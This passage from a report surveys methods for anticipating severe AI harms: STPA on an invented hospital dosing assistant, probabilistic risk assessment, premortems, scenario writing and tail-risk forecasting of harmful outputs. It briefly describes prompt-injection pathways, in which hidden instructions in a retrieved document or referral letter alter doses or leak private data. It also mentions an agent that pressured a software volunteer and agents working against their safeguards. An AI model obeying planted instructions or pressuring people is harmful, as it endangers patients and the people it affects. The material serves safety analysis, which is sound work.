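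Koessler and Schuett use the handbook's example of an aircraft's brakes. The loss is death or injury, and the hazardous state is an aircraft leaving its runway. One command is manual braking by the pilots, and omitting it is unsafe if the automatic brakes are doing too little during a landing. In step 4, the analysts ask why the automatic brakes might do too little, and find that the wheel-speed signals can briefly fall to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The automatic controllers would then have the wrong wheel speed in their *process model*, which is STPA's term for a controller's representation of the thing it controls.

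### STPA on the dosing assistant

To analyse how the usual dose drifts, suppose the right dose of the kidney-damaging drug is 100 mg for a patient of average weight. The usual dose is last month's average order, adjusted for weight, and the alarm holds any order more than 30 percent above it. The assistant also starts from the usual dose, but rounds up to the next 10 mg because the vendor wanted to avoid underdosing. The doctor sees the suggestion beside the usual dose and accepts or changes it.

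The loss is that patients die or suffer lasting injury. One hazardous state is that patients regularly receive enough of the drug to damage their kidneys.

To draw the control structure, the team has to ask what information each controller uses and where it comes from. The technician, the vendor and the doctors can each explain one link. When the team draws the three links as arrows, they form a loop from the usual dose to the suggestion, to the order, and back to next month's usual dose. The diagram also shows that a link is missing, since kidney tests go to the doctor treating each patient and nobody compares them with the doses across the hospitals.

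The assistant's place in the diagram depends on how the hospitals use it. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for AI and advises analysts not to give an AI system a fixed role. If doctors are free to ignore the assistant, it only gives them information. But if hospital policy requires them to follow it, the assistant is in effect the controller, even if it is officially called something else.

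In step 3, the team considers four ways each command could be unsafe. The table shows this analysis for one command, the pharmacy software's instruction to hold an order.

| How the command could be unsafe | In the hospitals |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | An order for a harmful dose goes through |
| The software gives it when it should not | A child with a rare disease waits for an unusually large dose that is correct |
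| The timing or order is wrong | The hold arrives after the nurse has given the first dose |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The order stays on hold overnight while an infection spreads |

In the first row, the software might let a harmful dose through because it crashed or because somebody set the alarm's limit too high. The team also has to consider the software's process model, which is that a dose close to the usual one is safe. The loop in the diagram shows how that could become false.

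Rounding up to the next 10 mg adds 5 mg on average. In the first month, the usual dose is 100 mg and the average suggestion is 105 mg. If doctors accept every suggestion, the usual dose in the second month is 105 mg and the average suggestion is 110 mg. By the twelfth month, the usual dose is 155 mg and the average suggestion is 160 mg. The average suggestion is then 60 percent more than the right dose but only 3 percent more than the usual one, so the alarm does not go off. If one order in ten stays at 100 mg, the drift slows, but the suggestions still level off at about 150 mg.

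At that dose, the drug could damage hundreds of patients' kidneys without any one doctor seeing a pattern. Doctors who remember the old dose may object, but those who joined in the autumn have never seen it.

Every component did what it was specified to do. The assistant rounded up, the pharmacy software averaged the orders correctly, the alarm held every order above its limit, and the doctors checked every suggestion against the figure on the screen. In an FMEA, the team would ask what happens if the assistant suggests a wild dose, the alarm fails or a doctor stops paying attention, but none of these happened. The closest entry would be "the usual dose is wrong", and the natural control for that is to check the arithmetic, which would find no error. An alert analyst might still notice the loop, but the worksheet would not direct her to look for it.

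The problem is easy to fix once somebody has noticed it, because the alarm can compare each order with a published maximum that does not depend on the hospitals' own orders. Testing the assistant before launch would probably not have revealed the problem, since its suggestions in the first month are only 5 mg too high.

This example was invented with a loop for the team to find, so it shows how STPA works but is not evidence that a real team would succeed. The hospitals' team also needed the technician, who knew where the usual dose comes from. Without her, the team would have had to find that out another way or leave an arrow out of its diagram.

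### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

STPA does not produce probabilities. Nuclear engineers estimate them with probabilistic risk assessment, tracing sequences of failures through a plant and combining the failure rates of its parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that a modern AI model doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and that its behaviour can change with each update. They therefore replace the parts list with a taxonomy of *aspects*.

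The taxonomy has four main categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning a treatment. Domain knowledge is the information it holds about a subject, such as which drugs are dangerous together. Affordances are its connections and permissions, such as access to letters from outside the hospital. Impact domains are the people, institutions and ecosystems that could suffer harm. Each category is divided into more specific entries, down to individual hazards, which are intended as illustrations for assessors to extend.

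Assessors use *bottleneck analysis*, in which they raise one aspect at a time to the highest level plausible for the system, keep everything else fixed and ask what harm becomes possible. Suppose the assistant gains permission to send orders straight to the pharmacy. Its skills and knowledge stay the same, but doctors no longer check the dose, so only the alarm can stop a wrong one from reaching the ward.

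For each aspect, assessors also consider harm from doing something badly and harm from doing it well. An assistant that confuses grams with kilograms could cause the first kind. An assistant that explains a wrong dose so persuasively that a doctor drops her objection could cause both. Wisakanto and colleagues expect harms from competence to be larger. They also consider these harms harder to predict, because a test for errors will not detect a system that succeeds at something harmful.

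The assessors then trace a *risk pathway*, the chain of steps from an aspect of the system to the harm. They can work forwards from the aspect or backwards from the harm. One of the framework's examples resembles the nurse's hidden instruction. An attacker plants a document in the material that an AI system consults, and when the system later retrieves it, the instructions inside make the system send private data to a stranger. Working backwards, the hospitals might start with an overdosed patient and ask who could have changed the dose without touching the order, which would also lead them to the letter.

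Finally, assessors rate the scenario's severity from 1 to 6, where 6 is a global catastrophe, and place its likelihood in a broad band of odds. Bands are easier to defend than exact figures, so a pharmacist who could not justify "1 in 4,000" may be able to justify "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000". She also records her evidence and assumptions so that a later team can see what the band depends on. For an unprecedented outcome, however, she may know so little that even the choice of band is a guess.

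When assessors disagree, they examine one another's reasons and take the highest estimate that still seems reasonable, to avoid understating the risk. This caution can compound. If assessors multiply the probabilities of five steps in a pathway, and each estimate is three times too high, the result is 243 times too high. This error matters much less for finding outcomes than for ranking them.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, and say that asking the right question often matters more than how well it is answered. It is unknown whether assessors find more harms this way. The tool is a spreadsheet, and when they described it, an early version was in its first user tests.

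### Do these methods find more than a discussion would?

Koessler and Schuett write that the inventors of STPA claim it has identified more causes of accidents than other techniques. Three studies have since applied it to AI.

| Study | Who did the analysis | What they analysed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | The lead author, with two co-authors reviewing | Three systems: a sepsis alert, an insulin pump and an image generator | No other method |
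| Mylius | One author | One published scenario about an AI agent inside a company | An existing safety argument for the same scenario |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Four authors | One imaginary AI company, reconstructed from public documents | Two related methods |

The sepsis alert, which researchers in the Netherlands are developing to warn doctors of blood infections in premature babies, is the clearest example of a harm that a narrower check would miss. Rismani and colleagues point out that an audit of the model alone could show acceptable accuracy, yet a baby could still die because a doctor trusts an imperfect alert too much or misreads it. This is a good reason to analyse the model and the doctor together. But a thoughtful paediatrician might have raised the same risk in an open discussion, and researchers already knew several of the study's other hazardous states well.

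Mylius found causes of failure that the existing safety argument had not covered, including technical faults, human weaknesses and commercial pressure to keep a system running after a warning. That argument was only meant as a sketch, so it was easy to improve on. Mylius also started from a list of hazardous states that he assumed the company already had, so his study tests whether STPA can find new causes of known hazards, not whether it can find hazards missing from the list.

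That limit applies to STPA in general, because the team lists the losses first and then looks for ways they could happen. This hardly matters for the hospitals, since patient deaths are an obvious loss and only their cause is surprising. It matters more for harms that people do not think of as harms. Rismani and colleagues found losses of privacy, creativity and diversity by looking beyond the usual categories of death and damage. They acknowledge that no procedure can force analysts to be exhaustive, but a written list at least lets others see what is missing.

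Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two other methods. In one, they treated published safety documents as the plan for a new system and looked for missing pieces. They found about 50 gaps and open questions, including actions not assigned to any named person or team. Companies may have filled these gaps in private, so the finding applies only to the public record. In the other method, functional resonance analysis (FRAM), analysts ask what happens if several activities all move close to the limit of what is normally acceptable. For example, one team might relax a safeguard because it rarely catches anything, while another team has less time for reviews. Each change is reasonable on its own, but together they can let a serious error through.

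They say that testing the model alone would not have produced these findings, which is plausible because the findings are about organisations. However, they did not compare their methods with an unstructured discussion. Structured searches can also produce false leads. They discarded two of the patterns they had developed with FRAM, one because existing safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was a matter of ordinary software quality.

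A pilot at Google comes closer to a practical test. Mylius reports that two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of the company's services and found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But that judgement was made in hindsight, in a report co-written by a co-author of the STPA handbook, and the study concerned service failures, not deaths.

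A fair test would give several teams the same system and the same number of hours. Half would use STPA, half would only discuss the system, and independent judges would compare each team's findings with accidents that happened later. None of the three AI studies did this. Without equal hours, the structured team might produce a longer list only because it spent more time. The results also depend on the analysts. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same sources would produce a different set of hazardous states. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several different people do the analysis and comparing their lists.

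The case for these methods therefore rests mostly on reasoning. A procedure that makes a team ask where every controller gets its information is more likely to expose a loop than a conversation in which the question may never come up. That is a good reason to try STPA on a system that could kill people, but it doesn't show how many severe outcomes a team would still miss.

### General-purpose models have no fixed design or use

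Critics can reasonably ask what there is to analyse in a general-purpose model, which lacks the drawings and defined purpose of a chemical plant. Its developers cannot say what each part of the network does, its users find purposes that nobody planned, and the next update may change how it behaves. Wisakanto and colleagues compare analysing such a model to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

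Not knowing the network's inner workings is the smaller problem. The hospitals' team needed to know what information the assistant receives, what actions it can trigger and who can stop it, but not how the network arrives at a dose, just as it didn't need to know how a doctor's brain does. The loop would exist with any model that started from the usual dose and rounded up.

Open-ended use is harder to analyse. Rismani and colleagues faced this problem with image generators, which people can use for almost anything. They found that "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary for the analysis to show which harms were controllable. They limited the analysis to one activity, making and publishing a storyboard for a video, where people choose the prompts, set the filters and decide whether to publish. Similarly, the hospitals can analyse their own use of a general-purpose model even though nobody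 can analyse every use.

This works for the hospitals but not for the company that trained the model, which may also supply schools, banks and armies. The company can't include a pharmacy alarm in its diagram if it doesn't know the alarm exists. A taxonomy of capabilities gives it a starting point, but Wisakanto and colleagues describe the result as a sample of the possible harms, not a complete list. The developer can pass on what it knows about the model's weaknesses, and each buyer can add its own alarms, staff and patients, but neither analysis will cover a use that begins after both are finished.

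Updates raise a similar difficulty, which a team can only address by repeating the analysis. Rismani and colleagues add a type of loss scenario to STPA for systems whose abilities outgrow their safeguards. Suppose the old version of the assistant declined to suggest doses for newborns, but the new version suggests them. The hospitals have no check for these doses because they never needed one. A team can decide in advance which changes will reopen the analysis, such as a new model, a new permission or a new group of patients.

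The criticism is strongest for an AI agent that looks for ways around its limits. FRAM analysts assume that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that an agent working against its safeguards would break that assumption. The criticism applies less to STPA, because a team can examine what would happen if a controller gave a harmful command without considering the controller's motive. But the team can only examine the commands and connections in its diagram. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, an agent pressured a volunteer who maintained a public software project. A diagram of that exercise might well have left out the volunteer and shown the whole internet as a single box.

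## Do scenarios and prompting tools help people name severe harms?

A *scenario* is a concrete account of how a chain of events could lead to a given harm. A diagram of a test of AI agents can show the whole internet as a single box, but someone writing a scenario about the test has to decide whom the agents contact and what that person does next, which might bring the software volunteer to mind. Companies and armies have long used scenarios for planning, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to write them. Experiments suggest that scenarios and similar prompts lead people to name more harms, but there is much less evidence that the extra harms are severe.

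### The premortem

In a *premortem*, a team assumes that its project has failed badly and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader announces the imaginary failure, and everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons alone, then takes turns reading them out. People who doubt the plan can speak more freely because finding fault is the task. The nurse whose colleagues called the hidden instruction speculative could write it down without having to argue that it would happen.

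The technique relies on *prospective hindsight*, which means imagining that a future event has already occurred. Klein wrote that this improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30 percent, citing *Back to the Future* (1989), an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. But the experiment measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct. A premortem asks people both to look back from the future and to treat the event as certain. The experiment tested these separately and found that certainty made explanations longer and more concrete, while looking back made little difference. A leader might therefore do just as well by saying "this project will fail, so tell me why".

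Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to review a plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways. That could help an overconfident team, but people can lose confidence in a plan without identifying any new harms.

The results of a premortem also depend on which failure the leader describes. If the hospitals' leader says only that the dosing assistant "has failed", people may write that it cost too much or that doctors ignored it. If she says that hundreds of patients have damaged kidneys and nobody noticed for a year, the pharmacy technician may think of the alarm that learns from recent orders. But the leader has then already named the severe outcome, and the team is only looking for its causes. To find new outcomes, the team could ask everyone to invent the worst failure they can explain,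 and then run a premortem on each one.

### How "Dark Speculation" works

A premortem takes about an hour, whereas "Dark Speculation" (Carpenter and colleagues, late 2025) proposes a permanent institution in which one group writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes and another prices them.

They sort events into three classes. *Observed* events have already happened, such as a tenfold overdose. *Imagined* events have not happened, but somebody has described them, as the nurse described the hidden instruction. The rest are events that "God alone knows", because nobody has thought of them. The drifting usual dose was in this third class until the hospitals' team drew its diagram. Writing a story about an event moves it from the third class to the imagined one, so people don't have to wait for a disaster to discover it.

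The work proceeds in rounds:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or a government body, writes one detailed story.
2. A separate community of underwriters estimates how likely the event is and how much it would cost. Underwriters are the people who assess risks for insurers.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the figures for observed and imagined events into one estimate of the risk.
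5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

The agency continues as long as the expected benefit of another round exceeds its cost. Each story must list the people and machines involved and what they do, in order. Ideally, it should include a step where a different action would have prevented the loss. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Security agencies that had read the story could watch for requests to AI models for help designing nerve agents and monitor access to laboratories. Carpenter and colleagues consider such preparation one of the most important benefits, and it does not require an accurate probability.

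In the mathematical model supporting the proposal, losses mostly change slowly but sometimes jump. The underwriters ignore the slow changes. For each kind of jump, they estimate the yearly frequency, λ, and the average cost, ξ, which gives an expected yearly loss of λ × ξ. For example, if they expect a hidden-instruction attack on the hospitals once in 200 years, at a cost of £10 million, the expected loss is £50,000 a year.

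In the model, an analyst who does no organised speculation still thinks of the attack with probability π, so her estimate averages π × λ × ξ. If π is 20 percent, that is £10,000 a year, £40,000 less than the underwriters' figure. She also expects losses to vary less from year to year than the underwriters do. Both gaps shrink if analysts like her gradually get better at imagining disasters without help.

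### Why keep the writers and underwriters apart?

Carpenter and colleagues worry about exaggerated fear as well as complacency. A regulator could ban a useful technology because of a story about the end of the world, even if the event is almost impossible. They want the underwriters to be independent enough to read such a story sceptically and give the event a very low probability.

The division also makes sense because knowing how something works does not guarantee a good forecast, as the virologists in the biology trial showed. But an underwriter who has never worked on a ward may not know that nurses skip a check when they are short-staffed, so the story has to include that fact.

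The US Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers in an invented car bomb attack in Atlanta. The insurers could look up which buildings they covered inside the contaminated area. This is a precedent for estimating the cost of an imagined catastrophe, but not its probability, because the Treasury did not ask how likely the attack was. No attack like this has happened, so nobody can check whether the insurers' estimates were right.

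### What the model takes for granted

"Dark Speculation" derives the advantage of speculation mathematically rather than from a trial. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it.

When they call the other analyst's estimate biased, they are comparing it with the figure their own process produces, not with the true value. In the hospitals' example, suppose the true frequency of the attack is once in 20,000 years, which makes the true expected loss £500 a year. The analyst's average of £10,000 is then much too high, but the underwriters' £50,000 is worse. Speculation improves the estimate only if the underwriters' numbers are reasonably good.

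The model allows for random errors in the estimated losses but assumes that they average to zero. If frightening stories push most estimates in the same direction, adding more rounds will not remove the error. Carpenter and colleagues consider a case in which the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, and they accept that an analyst who ignored the story might then do better. In their more favourable case, the underwriters correct the exaggeration, but only because the model assumes they can.

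Disasters also arrive at random in the model, so one attack does not make another more likely. But attackers copy methods that work, and a failed power grid can disrupt transport and banks. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that speculation would still help. That is plausible for finding harms, since a writer can describe a chain of failures, but less reassuring for an insurer that has to hold enough money for several disasters in one year. Carpenter and colleagues also suggest that a hostile AI system might choose actions that no published story describes, so the agency may have to keep some of its stories secret.

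Writers may also keep describing harms that resemble familiar ones. Carpenter and colleagues say that biased speculation is better than none, as long as it produces new scenarios. This is true of the list of scenarios, because adding an entry does not remove an old one. But a hospital that reads ten stories about hackers may spend its money on defending against hackers and do nothing about the drifting dose.

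Finally, the model assumes that nobody forgets an imagined event. That assumption did not hold when the hospitals' chair removed the hidden instruction from the list.

### Do prompting tools produce worse harms or just more?

Some researchers have tested simpler aids on people who build AI products. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that works inside the program where a developer writes instructions for a language model. The tool shows news articles from the AI Incident Database about related failures. It also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the product, whom it could affect and what harm it could do. The developer can edit these suggestions or add others.

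In the experiment, 42 people who build prototypes with language models first listed harms from an email summariser without help. They then worked on a different product with one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version of Farsight, or a written guide to imagining harms (14 people per group). Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. On average, the Farsight group named 2.4 more harms than before, and the group with the simpler version named 3.0 more. Both effects were very large (Cohen's d of about 1.2 to 1.3). The group with the written guide named slightly fewer harms than before.

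The average severity of the harms did not change significantly. But the seven raters, four of whom had helped write the paper, barely agreed about severity. Their agreement score was 0.09, where 0 is the level expected by chance. With such noisy ratings, the experiment could easily have missed a real change.

Average severity is also the wrong measure for a risk register, where the worst entries matter most. Suppose one in 20 harms that people think of is severe. A list of four harms then has a 19 percent chance of including a severe one, and a list of seven has a 30 percent chance. Listing more harms can therefore be useful even if their average severity stays the same, as long as the extra ones are not variations on the first four. Wang and colleagues did not report whether the worst harm on each person's list became more severe.

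They did find signs that people thought of less obvious harms. Before using a tool, most participants began by considering how the technology could fail. After using Farsight, more of them considered people who never use the product, harms that follow from other harms, and harms that occur when the product works as intended. The drifting dose is a harm of this last kind.

Unlike the tool's users, who had agreed to spend an hour or more thinking about harms, many developers don't want to do so. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, describe a data scientist who said at once that there were "no responsible AI concerns" in a project. To reach people like this, they built a system that uses a language model to write "sticky stories", which are meant to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant to the reader's own product. In one story, software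 that schedules lift repairs gives low priority to a lift that only one disabled employee uses, and the lift breaks down with him inside.

The system creates stories by combining different kinds of harm with different people, including some whom developers tend to overlook. It groups the stories by similarity, samples from the smallest groups to find unusual ones, adds detail and picks the most severe. In a test with 29 practitioners, everyone first looked for harms in their own project without seeing any stories. On a second task, some received two sticky stories and the others two plain stories of similar length.

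| Average per person | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms named in the first task | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms named in the second task | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The difference in new categories is the most relevant result because it suggests that people did more than repeat themselves. The type of story accounted for about half of the variation that the other measured factors left unexplained. Of the six people who left the first task blank, the five who then read sticky stories all added harms in the second, while the one who read plain stories did not. Both groups did the task without stories first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the second task in both.

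However, nobody rated the severity of the harms participants named. Nahar and colleagues used a language model to rate the stories, and it classified 99 percent of the sticky ones as severe, compared with 68 percent of the plain ones. A developer could read a severe story and still write down a mild harm. Both tasks were also about fairness. One covered access to resources and opportunities, and the other covered stereotyping and demeaning or erasing people. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a sticky story would help someone think of a fatal overdose.

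The stories made little visible difference to the five participants who already cared about responsible AI, although that group is too small for firm conclusions. A hospital risk team may be more like those five than like the data scientist who saw no concerns, so it may benefit more from showing the stories to the vendor's engineers than from reading them itself.

### What language models leave out

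An assessor could also ask a language model, instead of developers, to name harms. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, gave models 514 descriptions of AI technologies from news articles and asked them to name one harm for each. They compared GPT-4 and a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with two models they had trained further on harms reported in the news.

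GPT-4 wrote very plausible answers, but they covered a narrower range of harms. About a quarter of its answers concerned economic harm, compared with a tenth of the harms in the news articles. It gave no answers about the safety of autonomous systems, a category that includes car crashes and civilian deaths from drones. That category made up about 1 percent of the harms in the news articles and 2 to 3 percent of the answers from the two models trained on news. However, 9 to 15 percent of those two models' answers were not harms at all.

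A gap in the list may be a bigger problem for a risk assessor than a few useless entries, because the assessor can delete those entries but may not notice the gap. The comparison put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, though, because a model that gives only one harm for each technology will probably choose a typical one. GPT-4 might have mentioned crashes if the researchers had asked for 20 harms. It also gave slightly more answers than the news did in a separate category that included physical harm, so it was not avoiding injury in general. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not rate severity. Training on news is also of limited use for finding unprecedented harms, because it teaches a model what journalists already write about.

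More specific prompts can broaden a language model's answers. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for uses of facial recognition in 46 areas of life, such as education and social media, because they expected a general request to produce only familiar ones. The results covered 96 percent of the uses the researchers had found in a literature review. About 12 percent of the generated uses, including checking the identity of asylum seekers, did not appear in the scientific papers they searched. The 25 practitioners who assessed the results were unfamiliar with many of the uses.

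Recognising the harm these uses could cause is a separate step from identifying them. GPT-4 had classed more than half of the uses as high-risk or prohibited under European law, and compliance experts judged its classifications 94.5 percent accurate. But the developers in the study, who did not see the classifications, thought most of the uses posed only a slight risk to society.

Herdel and colleagues also told the model to label each use as existing, upcoming or unlikely, and they discarded the unlikely ones to remove nonsense. That is sensible for planning a product, but a team looking for rare severe outcomes should read the unlikely uses before discarding them. The sticky-story system instead sampled from the smallest groups of stories.

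The hospitals could borrow the useful part of these methods, which is to ask about each group of people and each kind of harm separately. With eight groups, such as newborns, night nurses and patients who read no English, and six kinds of harm, they would have 48 questions to put to a model. A pharmacist would then have to check the answers, since a model with no information about the hospitals' alarm cannot take into account how the alarm sets its limit.

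All four studies used language models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer models may name more harms and write better stories, but researchers would have to repeat the comparisons with a reliable measure of severity to find out whether these models name the severe harms that people miss.

### Can a vivid story distort the probability?

Adding a detail to a story can make it more convincing but never more likely. "A letter from outside the hospital causes an overdose" includes every way this could happen, and "A man in a bitter divorce hides an instruction in his wife's referral letter, and it causes an overdose" is only one of them. Yet the second may sound more probable because it includes a motive.

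People can judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it, an error psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also break off. The second group's average estimate was 0.47 percent, more than three times the first group's 0.14 percent, even though both events together cannot be more likely than the break in relations alone.

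People tend to judge an event as more likely when examples come easily to mind, which is called the *availability* effect. Imagining an event can therefore raise or lower their estimates, depending on how easy it is to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Those who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had not imagined it. Scenario writing could therefore lead people to overestimate the likelihood of harms that are easy to imagine, such as hacking, and underestimate that of harms that are hard to imagine, such as slow kidney damage.

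Nahar and colleagues made their sticky stories severe partly because research shows that emotional weight strongly influences how people judge risk. A severe story may well get a bored developer to pay attention, but it could also inflate any probability the developer gives afterwards. None of the experiments with these tools measured whether this happened.

Separating writers from underwriters does not fully solve the problem, because the underwriters still read the story. The agency could instead give them two documents, one with the details for estimating the loss and one without them for estimating the probability. An insurer cannot price the Atlanta bomb without knowing where it explodes and which way the wind blows. But these details are a distraction when estimating the probability, because the insurer needs to know the chance of any similar attack. The chance of a bomb exploding at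 that corner at 11 o'clock on that Tuesday is practically zero.

For the hospitals, one person could first estimate how often *any* outside document might change a dose. She could then read the story about the divorce and use it to work out who would be hurt and which control might stop the harm. Nobody has tested this order on AI risks, but it adds little work.

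## How can testing find behaviour too rare to appear in a normal test?

The vendor could try to measure how often an outside letter changes a dose, so that the hospitals don't have to guess. It could put letters with hidden instructions into test records and count how often the dosing assistant obeys. But even if the assistant obeys none of 1,000 letters, the rule of three means its failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 in 1,000, and testing a billion letters is impractical. Researchers have found ways to learn more from a small test, either by extending the trend among the riskiest inputs or by sampling from an altered model that misbehaves more often. Others use AI systems to look for failures that nobody has identified.

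### Why one answer per question hides risk

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same input can therefore produce a safe answer on one run and a harmful answer on another. The *query-level probability* is the chance that a given input makes a model show a specified behaviour when its answer is sampled this way. If an input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly see nothing wrong.

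Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models with published weights. One request was for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. None of the requests was worded to get round the models' safety training. For each request, the researchers generated one answer by always choosing the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

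| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, asked once | With at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 looked almost equally safe when each answered every request once, but when each gave 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4.

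The judge may have wrongly flagged some safe answers as harmful. If it did so for only 1 safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the requests. But it flagged an answer to only 17.9 percent of the requests put to Olmo. Unless the judge made many more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's, mistakes explain only a small part of Llama's 74 percent.

A tester who knows the query-level probabilities can add up the risk for a whole group of inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use three measures. The *worst-query risk* is the highest probability among n inputs. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of inputs whose probability is above some threshold, such as 50 percent. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each input once:

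1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose 10,000 letters each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing a dose. The worst-query risk is only 1 in 10,000, but the aggregate risk is 63 percent. The aggregate risk would be the same if one letter had a 63 percent chance and the others had none. The hospitals could then remove nearly all the risk by blocking that kind of letter, but in the first case there is no such letter to block.

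### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, studied the probability that a given input produces a harmful answer. They found that the highest of these probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of inputs grows. A developer can therefore measure the probabilities for a small set of inputs and forecast the highest one in a much larger set, even if no test has yet produced a harmful answer.

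Suppose the vendor measures 1,000 letters and ranks them by risk. The tenth riskiest (roughly the 1-in-100 letter) has a 0.000001 probability of changing the dose. The riskiest (the 1-in-1,000 letter) has a probability of 0.0001, a hundred times higher. The method assumes that the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in rarity. Here it falls from 6 (for 10⁻⁶) to 4 (for 10⁻⁴), so each further step multiplies it by two thirds. The probability itself can't keep rising a hundredfold at each step, because the 1-in-1,000,000 letter would then have a probability of 100.

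| Riskiest letter in | Exponent | Probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% | forecast |

The formal version gives each input a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score, and the score can take any value, while p stays between 0 and 1. In the example, 0.000001 has a score of −2.63 and 0.0001 has a score of −2.22. Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. For the highest scores, the method assumes a straight line:

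ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer inputs have higher scores. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one input in n exceeds, which we can call ψₙ, set S equal to 1/n:

−ln n = aψₙ + b, so ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

Inverting the definition of the score then gives the forecast, p = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)). The measured values are a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. For n = 100,000, the score is −1.41 and the probability is 1.7 percent, as in the table. The published formula has a minus sign in front of b, which does not follow from the line before it. Using that formula here would give a forecast of more than 99 percent.

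The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard distributions. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, produces this straight line. Jones and colleagues chose this distribution partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so whether it fits a given behaviour has to be tested.

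The researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for harmful information about 19 topics. For each topic, a model wrote 100,000 different requests, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, the figure was 72 percent. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. This improvement is important for safety testing because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

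Some forecasts were far off, however, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of the forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the others must have been off by more than three on average, a factor of over 1,000. Most of the probabilities were very small, so even these errors rarely amounted to more than a few percentage points.

Forecasts also depend heavily on a few inputs. Halving the measured probability of the riskiest letter in the example would lower the forecast for 100,000 letters from 1.7 to 0.6 percent, and doubling it would raise the forecast to 3.9 percent. Increasing the test size from 100 requests to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 powers of ten.

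In most of these tests, the researchers chose one harmful sentence for each topic and calculated how likely the model was to write exactly that sentence. This is quicker and easier than measuring harm itself, because they can read the probability of each token directly from the model, but it misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a keyword indicating harmful information. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

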